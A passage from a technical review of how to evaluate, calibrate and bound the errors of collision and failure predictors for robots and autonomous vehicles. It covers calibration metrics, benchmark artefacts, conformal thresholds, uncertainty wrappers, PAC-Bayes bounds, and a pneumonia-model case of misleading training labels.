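The first part penalises poor calibration. The second rewards the predictor for separating cases into groups with different levels of danger, and the last depends only on how common harm is.

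A predictor that ignores its inputs and always returns the base rate has an ECE of zero, because harm occurs exactly as often as predicted. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of cases is tied. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to brake. If harm occurs in one case out of 10,000, its Brier score is f(1 − f), or about 0.0001, where f is the base rate. This score is low only because harm is rare, so a Brier score means little without the base rate next to it.

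The word "calibrated" does not always mean that predicted risks match observed frequencies. *Don't Risk It!* (Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues, 2026) describes its robot's training as risk-calibrated, but it evaluates the learned risk model by how closely predicted distances to obstacles match the true ones, and does not compare predicted risks with collision frequencies.

### Repairing a miscalibrated score

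Poor calibration is often easy to repair without changing the predictor. Engineers use cases kept out of training to fit a function that converts each raw score into an observed frequency. Temperature scaling rescales all the scores by a single positive number, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, so neither method can reverse the order of two cases.

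*TRACE* (2026) describes a risk score for a robot that follows a moving target. During training, every step of a run that ended in a collision counted as dangerous, however early the step came. The resulting score ranked steps well by whether a collision was close, but it was badly wrong as an estimate of the probability of collision. The researchers fitted an isotonic regression on one run and applied it to four others, and the ECE fell about two-hundredfold, to between 0.0005 and 0.0016. The robot's alarm threshold of 0.868 corresponded to a collision risk of about 11%. They kept the raw score and the old threshold in the robot because converting them would not have changed when it raised an alarm.

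The gain is sometimes smaller. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a collision score's ECE from 0.072 to 0.052 and its Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079 on 1,000 simulated examples.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied systems that steer directly from camera images: a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car on a two-lane track. Their networks used recent images to predict the chance that the system would be safe a set number of frames later, which for the racing car meant still being on the track. Mao and colleagues trained the networks on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which may explain part of the miscalibration they found. They then tried several ways of recalibrating the scores and kept the best.

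This reduced the ECE in all but one of 72 comparisons, often by a factor of ten or more. Calibration was harder on the physical car. For predictions 90 frames ahead, one network's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.07, but another's fell only from 0.27 to 0.24.

Their results also include a real network that behaves somewhat like the predictor that always returns the base rate. When predicting whether the racing car would be safe 180 frames later, it labelled 54% of the unsafe situations as safe. After recalibration, its probabilities had an ECE of 0.009, so they were accurate on average, but the network still could not tell many unsafe situations from safe ones. More recalibration would not help, because the fault is in the ranking, and improving that takes better inputs or a better model. Moving the alarm threshold would not help with ranking either, because, as *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav,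 Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) points out, it changes how many cases raise an alarm but not the order of the scores.

### Errors that an average hides

In the finished version of CoSel, a simulated car keeps its planner's chosen path unless the predicted risk is too high, in which case it picks another of the planner's options. For each detected road user, a predictor supplies six possible movements over the next four seconds, with a probability for each. It also estimates the probability that the detection is real. The risk of a path is then

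risk = 1 − Π (1 − eᵢqᵢ)

where eᵢ is the probability that road user i exists and qᵢ is the combined probability of the movements that would lead to a collision with the car. A pedestrian with e = 0.9 and q = 0.3 creates a risk of 0.27. A second road user with a risk of 0.10 brings the total to 1 − 0.73 × 0.90, or about 0.34. If none of the predicted movements touches the path, the risk is exactly zero.

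Li, Que and colleagues tested these numbers on 5,962 frames from two simulated towns that they had not used for training. They projected 15 constant-speed paths from each frame and checked whether each path would have hit a road user, given how everyone actually moved. When the car used its own detections and those of a roadside unit, paths with a predicted risk of 0.35 had an observed collision frequency of 0.24, and those with a predicted risk of 0.75 had a frequency of 0.57. Both predictions were too high, which makes the car more cautious. Its risk limit of 0.3 corresponds to a true risk of about 0.2, so it sometimes gives way when it doesn't need to.

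At the bottom of the scale, the predictor instead underestimates risk. Of the paths with a predicted risk of zero, 2.9% hit somebody. The figure was 7.1% with the car's own detections alone, and 2.4% after adding detections and plans shared by other cars. Across the same three set-ups, from the car alone to all sources, the average calibration error was 0.074, 0.073 and 0.079. Using all sources rather than the car alone therefore reduced the most dangerous error by two-thirds but slightly increased the average error.

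Two predictors can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) even if one is more dangerous to rely on. Suppose each gives 700 paths a risk of zero and 300 paths a risk of 0.35, which implies 105 collisions among the 300. With the first predictor, none of the 700 paths leads to a collision, and 55 of the 300 do. With the second, 105 of the 300 lead to a collision, but so do 50 of the 700. Both are off by 50 collisions in 1,000 paths, so both have an ECE of 0.05. The first makes the car brake too often, while the second gives no warning of 50 collisions. The ECE ignores the direction of an error, and it counts an error near zero the same as one of equal size in the middle of the scale, even though the car does nothing when the predicted risk is zero.

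An error in a probability near zero can also be tiny in absolute terms and still serious. A predictor that returns 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 understates the risk tenfold but adds less than 0.001 to the ECE. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), a study of collisions between pieces of space debris, therefore measures errors as ratios. It also reports a "boundary blindness rate", the share of actual collisions to which a method had assigned a risk of exactly zero.

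Li, Que and colleagues examined the last three seconds before each collision that happened with CoSel in control. On ordinary simulated routes, none of the 31 collisions had a predicted risk of zero. When they hid pedestrians from the car's own sensors, 5 of 19 did. Better forecasts would not remove this error entirely. Even when the road users' actual later movements replaced the predicted ones, 1.8% of the zero-risk paths hit someone, presumably because the sensors had missed some road users.

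### What miscalibrated inputs do to a planner

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, deliberately fed a planner bad uncertainty estimates. Their simulated robot drove 36 metres along a corridor among walking pedestrians. It calculated its collision risk from two uncertain quantities, its own position and the pedestrians' future positions. The researchers made each estimate either too certain or too uncertain. The results for the densest crowd were:

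| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's own position | Average predicted risk | Observed collision rate | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too certain | Too certain | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too certain | Too uncertain | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Too uncertain | Too certain | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too uncertain | Too uncertain | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

The collision rate here is the share of time steps in which the robot came within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian, averaged over the runs that reached the goal. The predicted risk was too low in every row, and about fifty times too low in the first.

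The Brier score barely reflects this overconfidence. In the first row it was 0.047, slightly worse than the 0.046 that a constant prediction equal to the collision rate would have scored. Serfling and colleagues also used the log loss, which averages −ln(q), where q is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. A collision after a prediction of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the sum, compared with 4.1 after a prediction of 1.6%, whereas the squared errors for the two are almost equal. The log loss in the first row was 1.04, compared with about 0.19 for the constant prediction, so it shows the overconfidence clearly.

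The robot drove slowly and cautiously when its pedestrian forecasts were made too uncertain while its estimate of its own position remained too certain. In the densest crowd, it took about 57 seconds per run, up from 47. When its position estimate was uncertain too, the robot sped up again rather than becoming more cautious. Its predicted risk halved, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 95% to 67%.

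Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere in a 4-square-metre area, and the robot's path covers 1 square metre of it. The collision risk is 25%. If the pedestrian could instead be anywhere in a 50-square-metre area, the calculated risk drops to 2%. A planner that rejects any path with a risk above 5% would reject the path in the first case and accept it in the second, even though the pedestrian's position is less certain. Engineers therefore can't make such a planner safe just by exaggerating its uncertainty.

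The experiment doesn't show how much good calibration would improve performance, because no condition used inputs known to be well calibrated. In the densest crowd, the planner reached the goal in 78% of runs with its untuned default settings, and two of the distorted settings did better. In the sparsest crowd, all four distorted settings succeeded in at least 98% of runs.

### Tests that flatter a predictor

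LIBERO-Spatial is a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects as instructed. A run ends when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so failed runs last longer. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28. The step count alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000.

Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time alone would flag every failure on this benchmark at a false-alarm rate of about 0.10. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest one for each task, the AUROC of elapsed time fell to 0.500. Elapsed time is still of some use, since a long run has probably gone wrong, but it raises the alarm only after most successful runs would have finished. A monitor whose score simply rises over time is overrated in the same way. Liu and colleagues' training labels, which rise steadily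 through every failed run, could encourage such a score. Jadhav and colleagues also compared runs only with others of the same task, because a monitor can otherwise get better results by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) found the same artefact in methods for filtering out bad training examples. In the bad examples, the robot dropped a bowl and its arm kept moving until the limit of 500 steps, while good examples averaged 325 steps. Two methods had an AUROC of 1.000 on the full recordings. After the researchers cut every recording to 324 steps, one fell to 0.761 and the other to 0.440, slightly worse than guessing. The bowl was already falling by then in 91% of the bad examples, so most of their shortened recordings still showed signs of the failure.

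Cutting every run short tests only early detection. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* describes an alternative from survival analysis, in which researchers compare only the runs still going at a given step, so elapsed time is the same for all of them. Late in the task, the remaining successes are unusually slow ones, but the same mixture occurs when a monitor is in use. The method also needs enough failures. With 14 failures in 500 runs, the uncertainty range for every such comparison included 0.5, so the test could not show whether the monitor worked.

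Choosing a threshold on the test data can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports a 9.7% miss rate for its collision score when it used the same examples to choose the threshold and measure the misses. When it used separate examples for the two steps, the miss rates of the versions it compared ranged from 14% to 88%.

A perfect result on an easy benchmark may not carry over to a physical robot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor tested on LIBERO-Spatial had an AUROC of 1.00. On a physical robot, the figures were 0.70 for a task with a stove and 0.60 for one with cups. The researchers had recorded only 11 failures of the stove task and 14 of the cup task, so they checked whether the small samples explained the drop by drawing equally small ones from simulated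 runs. The median AUROC there was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They attributed the difference to how much of each failure the recordings had captured.

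## Putting a bound on the predictor's error

A test covers only a sample of the cases a predictor will be used on. A predictor that misses 2% of dangerous cases still has about a 13% chance of missing none in a test of 100 such cases. Engineers who want to design around the error therefore need an upper bound, a figure that the true error rate does not exceed if the stated assumptions hold.

### Estimates of uncertainty

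Many predictors come with an estimate of their own uncertainty, but this estimate is not a bound on their error. One way to get an estimate is to train several neural networks separately, as a "deep ensemble", and measure how much they disagree. Another is to use a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each of a network's internal settings with a range of plausible values, and measure how much the output varies across them. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, point out that both methods need a lot of computation and that neither provides a statistical guarantee. For example, five networks trained on the same clear-weather images may agree on a wrong prediction about a pedestrian in fog.

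Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, added operating conditions to the estimate. Their example is a self-parking car that detects obstacles with a neural network. They traced a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, back to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, poor lighting, a wet surface or high speed. A Bayesian network (a graph of variables like SINADRA's, not a neural network) combines these conditions with uncertainty about the training data and the model. As the car drives, this graph uses current sensor readings to produce a mean and a variance for how safely the detector is working.

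A high variance is a good reason to slow down. But the mean and the variance both follow from the probabilities that engineers put into the graph. If they underestimated the effect of fog, the graph could return a mean of 98% with a tiny variance while the detector fails one time in ten. To get a bound on the error, engineers have to count errors on cases that were not used to build the model.

### The binomial limit

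Suppose a component has a true error rate p, and engineers test it on n independent cases. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, this chance is about 1 in 23,000, so a spotless test is strong evidence that the true rate is lower than 1%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 37%, so a spotless test can't rule that rate out. The upper limit at 99% confidence is the error rate at which the spotless result would have had a chance of exactly 1%:

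(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For 1,000 cases, this gives 0.46%. If the test turned up k errors, the limit is the value of p at which k errors or fewer would have had a chance of 1%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.01

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are errors. Five errors in 1,000 cases, an observed rate of 0.5%, give a limit of 1.3%. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, and *COIN* (2025) uses it to decide when a question-answering model's answers are reliable enough to accept.

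The 99% confidence level means that if engineers repeated the whole test many times on fresh cases, the limit would be at or above the true error rate in at least 99% of the repetitions. A bound on the miss rate can use only dangerous cases. If 2 of 1,000 recorded encounters were dangerous and the predictor caught both, the limit on its miss rate would still be 90%.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A single limit on the error for all conditions is too high on a clear day and may be too low in heavy rain. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed enclosing a learned component in a second piece of software, an uncertainty wrapper, that supplies a limit suited to current conditions. The wrapper treats the component as a black box, so it works with any kind of model.

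Engineers first list factors that might affect the component's errors, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian. An algorithm then builds a decision tree from recorded cases. The tree is a series of questions about these factors ("is it raining?", "is the pedestrian more than 15 metres away?"), and the algorithm picks the questions so that cases ending up in the same group, called a leaf, have similar error rates. Next, engineers send a fresh set of calibration cases through the finished tree, count the errors in each leaf and calculate a binomial limit from them. With invented numbers, a small tree might give:

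| Leaf | Calibration cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.46% |
| Day, rain | 500 | 5 | 1% | 2.6% |
| Night | 200 | 10 | 5% | 9.8% |

During operation, the wrapper measures the current conditions, finds the matching leaf and returns its limit. An engineer can read the tree and object to a question that makes no sense, which is hard to do with an ensemble of neural networks.

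The calibration cases say nothing about conditions outside the operating domain. The wrapper therefore also estimates the probability s that the system has left its domain, for instance from its GPS position. Kläs and Sembach had no representative data from outside the domain, so they assumed the worst, that the component is never right there. The combined figure is then

u = 1 − (1 − u_leaf)(1 − s)

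With a leaf limit of 0.46% and a 2% chance of being outside the domain, u is about 2.5%, most of which comes from the domain term. If s is only an estimate, so is u. Two later studies of wrappers, one on traffic signs and one on blood cells, left out the domain term because all their data came from inside the domain.

Because the tree has sharp borders, moving a pedestrian from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away can change the leaf and therefore the limit. The statistics remain valid, but a shuttle that sets its speed by the limit could brake suddenly for no visible reason. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing these jumps on simulated images of pedestrians. All five worked, and random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising. But the smoothed versions were harder to interpret, took more computation, and improved some parts of the Brier score while worsening others.

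Many leaves also weaken the overall confidence. If a tree has 20 leaves, each with a limit at 99% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 20%. Engineers who want 99% confidence in all 20 limits at once can divide the permitted 1% chance of error equally among them, so that each limit has 99.95% confidence. The limit for a leaf with no errors in 1,000 cases then rises from 0.46% to 0.76%.

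### Pooling evidence over time

A camera usually takes many pictures of the same object, and a majority vote over several pictures is more reliable than a reading of one. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested this on series of ten images taken as a car approached a traffic sign. A neural network misread 7.9% of the single images. Voting over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

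A bound for the vote is harder to work out. Multiplying the error probabilities of the individual images ignores shared causes of error, such as mist on the lens, and in Groß and colleagues' test it made the vote look far more reliable than it was. Taking the lowest of the individual limits was also overconfident, because it selects whichever limit happens to be too low. Taking the highest was safe, but so cautious that it lost most of the benefit of voting.

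Groß and colleagues instead built a second tree for the vote itself. Its questions can also use the history of the series, such as the share of earlier images that agreed with the current majority. They then counted how often the vote was wrong in each leaf, so the count already included the effect of repeated errors. For 65.9% of the test cases, this wrapper gave a limit of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. A wrapper that considered one image at a time had a lowest limit more than twice as high, and could give it for only about half as many cases. (If the 0.72% is right, the vote must be wrong in roughly 15% of the remaining cases, so the tree does separate easy conditions from hard ones.)

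However, the binomial formula assumes independent cases, and these were far from independent. The calibration data came from 392 recordings of a car approaching a sign. Groß and colleagues made 28 versions of each recording, with different simulated weather and camera faults, and used ten images from each version. That makes about 110,000 images from only 392 approaches. If only the approaches counted as independent, and the vote was never wrong, the limit at 99.9% confidence would be 1.7%, more than twice the reported figure. The effective number of cases is somewhere between 392 and 110,000. Still, the wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on 392 other recordings.

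*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies a wrapper to neural networks that sort blood cells by type. It calibrates the wrapper on 2.3 million measurements from only 33 blood samples, all from healthy donors. Anything unusual about one sample could therefore affect tens of thousands of measurements at once.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach to repeated data. Its five test sets came from the same pool of network traffic and overlapped, so merging them would have counted the same traffic several times. The researchers instead calculated a separate limit for each set at 99% confidence and combined the five limits at 95%. The five 1% chances of error add up to 5%, and adding them is valid however strongly the sets depend on one another.

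### Alarm thresholds set from recorded failures

Engineers can also choose an alarm threshold that bounds misses. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to set a threshold that keeps an error rate bounded.

Suppose engineers have recordings of 19 failures that they did not use to train the predictor. They calculate the risk score of each and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. The system then misses a new failure only if its score is lower than all 19. The method assumes that the 20 failures are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. The new failure's score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the lowest is 1 in 20. Ties can only reduce the chance of a miss, because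 a score equal to the threshold raises the alarm.

If engineers have n recorded failures and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score among them, the probability of missing a new failure is at most k/(n + 1). The smallest possible bound is 1/(n + 1), so a bound of 0.1% needs 999 recorded failures. The calculation doesn't use safe cases, so the bound still holds when rebalancing the training data makes the predictor's probabilities inaccurate, as long as the recorded failures resemble the new ones.

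The proof does not depend on the quality of the predictor. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot gripper, using a neural network's predicted chance of a successful grasp as the score. When they allowed a miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. When they allowed 10%, the false-alarm rate fell to 4%. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A bound on misses does not show that a predictor is useful, so engineers also need to know the false-alarm rate.

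The result was better on recordings of real traffic. A model predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the score depended on how close they would come, with vehicles in the direction of travel counted as closer. On one of the two datasets, 50 to 70 dangerous examples were enough to keep the miss rate within its bound, with a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

If the required miss rate is too low for the number of recorded failures, a warning system will raise too many false alarms to be useful. Luo and colleagues consider systems that use only a new score's rank among the scores of n recorded failures. They prove that if such a system guarantees a miss rate of at most ε for any distribution of scores, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With 19 recorded failures and a required miss rate of 1%, it would raise false alarms in at least 80% of harmless cases.

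### What the 1 in 20 averages over

The bound of 1 in 20 is an average over all the sets of 19 failures that engineers might have collected. A team that happens to collect 19 obvious failures will set its threshold too high. If none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring 10% of all possible failures, the threshold lies above that whole group and the true miss rate exceeds 10%. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. So if many teams followed the method correctly, up to about one in seven would have a miss rate above 10%, and they could not tell from their own data.

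More recordings reduce this risk. With 99 failures and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the average bound is still 5%, but the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% falls to about 2.5%. A team may instead want 99% confidence that its own system's true miss rate is at most 5%. With the threshold at the lowest score, this takes at least 90 failures, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 1%. The lower threshold will also cause more false alarms.

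Luo and colleagues make the gap look larger than it is. They argue that guarantees of this stronger kind need a number of failures proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted miss rate. Their formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives 921 failures for a 5% miss rate at 99% confidence. But that inequality is crude when errors are rare, and the exact calculation gives 90. The stronger guarantee therefore needs about five times as many failures as the minimum of 19, which a safety engineer may well consider worthwhile.

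Their own results show how much the miss rate can vary. On the second driving dataset, with about 50 dangerous examples for setting the threshold, they repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. When the permitted miss rate was 6%, the variance of the observed rate was 0.0014. Luo and colleagues describe this as very low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. (Some of that spread comes from the limited number of dangerous cases in each test set.)

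Misses can also occur together. Luo and colleagues prove a bound that applies to each new case separately, even when the new cases depend on one another. They argue that this is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. If the predictor fails at a particular kind of junction, it can fail for every vehicle that passes through one on the same day.

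### Thresholds that change during a run

A robot's risk score may rise during a task even when nothing is wrong. With a fixed threshold, the system would then have to ignore early warning signs or raise false alarms towards the end. The monitor described in *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes over time. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, give its form as

threshold at time t = μ_t + q

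In a simple version of the method, μ_t is the average score of successful runs at time t, and q is a fixed margin. If the average is 0.1 after two seconds and 0.3 after ten, and q is 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.55. A score of 0.4 raises the alarm at two seconds but not at ten.

To choose q, engineers take another 19 successful runs, find the largest amount by which each run's score exceeds the average at any moment, and set q to the largest of these 19 values. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the 19, the probability that its score ever exceeds the average by more than q, and so sets off the alarm, is at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole run, whereas a false-alarm rate of 1% at each of 100 independent steps would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of runs.

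The calibration used only successful runs, so the bound applies to false alarms and gives no information about failed runs. A score that is always zero would satisfy it by never raising an alarm, but would miss every failure. Replacing the score with random numbers, as Luo and colleagues did, would leave about 95% of failures undetected at a bound of 5%.

Lowering the permitted error rate therefore produces more alarms in Luo and colleagues' system but fewer in a monitor calibrated on successful runs, where it raises the alarm threshold and causes the monitor to miss more failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues call the lower settings more conservative because they interrupt the robot less often, but these settings also give the people around it less protection.

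Researchers calibrate on successful runs mainly because they have plenty of them. They could instead calibrate on failed runs, by recording how far each run's score rises above the average at its peak and setting q low enough that most of the peaks exceed it. That would bound the share of failures that trigger no alarm. But a failure would count as detected even if the alarm sounded as the cup hit the floor, so engineers should use only the part of each recording that still leaves time to intervene. Either way, the bound holds only while new runs resemble those used for calibration.

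### Bounds from the training data

Wrappers and conformal thresholds both need cases kept out of training. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a bound that uses the training cases themselves. Farid and colleagues applied it to predicting robot failures.

Training error is normally a poor guide to future error, because a flexible model can memorise its examples. PAC-Bayes theory adds a penalty for how much the model had to learn from them. Before training, engineers choose a probability distribution P over possible predictors, for example by allowing each of a network's internal settings to vary around a starting value. Training produces a new distribution Q, and the system draws its predictor at random from Q. One common form of the bound is

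true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n]

Both errors are averages over predictors drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. The number of independent training cases is n, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The bound holds for every Q at once, so an algorithm can search for the Q that makes it smallest.

With 10,000 training cases, a training error of 3%, a KL of 50 and 99% confidence, the bound is 8.5%. If Q had stayed equal to the prior, the bound would be 5.2%. A predictor that makes 30 errors on 1,000 held-out cases has a binomial upper limit of about 4.5% at the same confidence. Where data are plentiful, holding some back for testing gives a tighter bound with simpler mathematics. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when every case is needed for training.

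When failures are rare, a bound on total error is as uninformative as accuracy, because a predictor that never raises an alarm can meet it. Engineers therefore need separate bounds for misses and for false alarms. In the bound on misses, n is the number of failures, so having few failures limits this method as it limits the others.

### Markov monitors that assume the worst

All the bounds so far come from counting errors, without a model of how the system behaves. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn such a model and calculate the risk from it. Their opening example is an autonomous plane landing while vehicles move near the runway. The plane's cameras give only noisy information about where the vehicles are.

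The description is a hidden Markov model. It has a list of states (where the plane and the vehicles really are), the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the probability of each camera reading in each state. A monitor can use the readings so far to work out how probable each state is, and from that the probability of a dangerous approach within a given number of steps.

The transition probabilities come from a limited number of simulated runs, so Skurka and colleagues give each one as an interval. The monitor calculates the risk for the most dangerous combination of values within these intervals. If a waiting vehicle has a 5% to 15% chance of entering the runway each second, its worst-case chance of entering within two seconds is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. The midpoint, 10%, would give 19%. Trying every combination would take far too long, but Skurka and colleagues show that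 a computer can check in polynomial time whether the worst-case risk exceeds a threshold, so the work does not grow exponentially.

If the real system's probabilities all lie inside the intervals, the monitor provably never returns a lower risk than an ideal monitor would. The ideal monitor is the best one possible given the same camera readings and the true probabilities. It can still be wrong about a particular landing, because if the readings are the same for a parked truck and for one about to pull out, it gives both the same intermediate risk.

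The harder condition to meet is that the intervals contain the true values. Engineers must list the states and possible transitions themselves, for example from their knowledge of physics, and the proof does not cover any transition they leave out. Skurka and colleagues also prove that their intervals approach an optimal model as they add more simulated runs, but this does not bound the error of a model learned from a fixed number of runs, such as 5,000. The monitor therefore provably errs on the side of caution within the model, but engineers need separate evidence that the model fits reality.

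### Averages and individual situations

A conformal bound limits the average error over many cases, but a passenger wants to know the risk on this street in this weather. Suppose a system misses 5% of dangerous encounters, as its bound allows, and nine in ten such encounters happen on dry roads. It could miss 2% of them on dry roads and 32% in the rain, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. The system would meet its bound even though it was dangerous in the rain. Luo and colleagues list a guarantee that holds both in rain and in dry weather as a goal for future work.

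A guarantee for every individual situation would be better still, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Such a guarantee might require a rule to miss danger at most 5% of the time in every possible situation, however the data are distributed. Any situation that looks harmless, with a certain pedestrian at a certain distance in a certain light, could be dangerous in a second world that differs from ours only in this situation and a few almost identical to it. These situations are so rare that recordings from either world would almost certainly contain none of them. The rule would therefore be based on the same data in both worlds and behave the same way in both. It must raise the alarm in this situation at least 95% of the time in the second world, so it must do so in ours too. The same argument applies to every other harmless-looking situation, so the system would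 raise the alarm almost constantly.

Engineers can avoid this conclusion by assuming, for instance, that risk changes only gradually with distance. Recordings of pedestrians at 14 and 16 metres then give some information about a pedestrian at 15. But the guarantee depends on the assumption, which would fail if a pillar hid the pedestrian at 15 metres.

The usual response is to divide the cases into groups and bound the error in each group separately. In conformal prediction, this is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues use a simple form of it when they calibrate on dangerous cases alone. For the bound to hold in the rain, engineers would set one threshold from dangerous encounters in the rain and another from dangerous encounters in dry weather. The leaves of an uncertainty wrapper are groups of the same kind, but an algorithm chooses their boundaries.

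Every group needs its own data. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, a crowd and a dirty lens, make 16 groups. Limiting the miss rate to 5% in every group requires at least 19 recorded failures per group, or 304 in total, and limiting it to 0.1% requires a total of 15,984. These totals assume that failures are spread evenly across the groups. If only 2% of recorded failures happen at night in the rain, engineers will need about 950 recorded failures to get 19 of that kind, unless they collect them deliberately. By Luo and colleagues' formula, a group with only four recorded failures and a required miss rate of 5% would have a false-alarm rate of at least 75%.

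Wrappers have the same problem. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 cases in each leaf, and at 99.9% confidence a leaf with 200 cases cannot have a limit below 3.4%, even if the component made no errors in it. Merging leaves tightens the limits, but the tree then describes the current situation less closely because each leaf covers more varied cases.

Choosing the groups well helps. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compared the two methods with an ordinary uncertainty estimate. Wrappers gave the most reliable error probabilities for single predictions, which conformal prediction is not designed to give. For sets of possible answers, combining the two methods came closest to the target error rate across different conditions. Within any one group, though, the bound still applies only to the average miss rate. A group labelled "rain" contains both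 drizzle and cloudbursts, and if most of its recordings come from drizzle, the miss rate in a cloudburst can be far above the bound.

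## What can be learned by looking inside the predictor

A predictor can rank cases well, match recorded frequencies, stay within a proven error bound, and still lead to dangerous decisions. Those checks all compare its scores with recorded outcomes, so they can't detect misleading records. Finding that kind of fault requires examining what the predictor has learned.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

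*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, an American project of the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers trained. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

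A less accurate method in the same project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

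Some invented numbers show how treatment distorts the label. Suppose 25% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home, 5% die when treated in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the recorded deaths would give asthmatic patients a risk of 5%, lower than the 11% for other patients. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs the 25% figure, but its records don't contain it because almost no asthmatic patients stayed at home. If the hospital followed the score, it would send these patients home without the treatment that had made their score low.

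Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not expose the fault. Those patients received the same kind of care, so about 5% of the asthmatic ones also died, and the prediction of 5% would look accurate. Correcting it to 25% would make the test results worse. For some purposes, the prediction doesn't need correcting. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use. This makes sense because an insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally get.

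The same thing could happen on the road. If drivers always slow down near schools, recordings will contain few collisions there, and a predictor could learn that a school makes a street safer. A vehicle that sped up in response would lose the protection of slow driving.

The researchers in the 1990s chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma fault from a network, but they were more worried about faults that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have discovered this by inspecting the network.

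### Curves that people can check and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a model that was both accurate and readable. It is an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each measurement and adds them up:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

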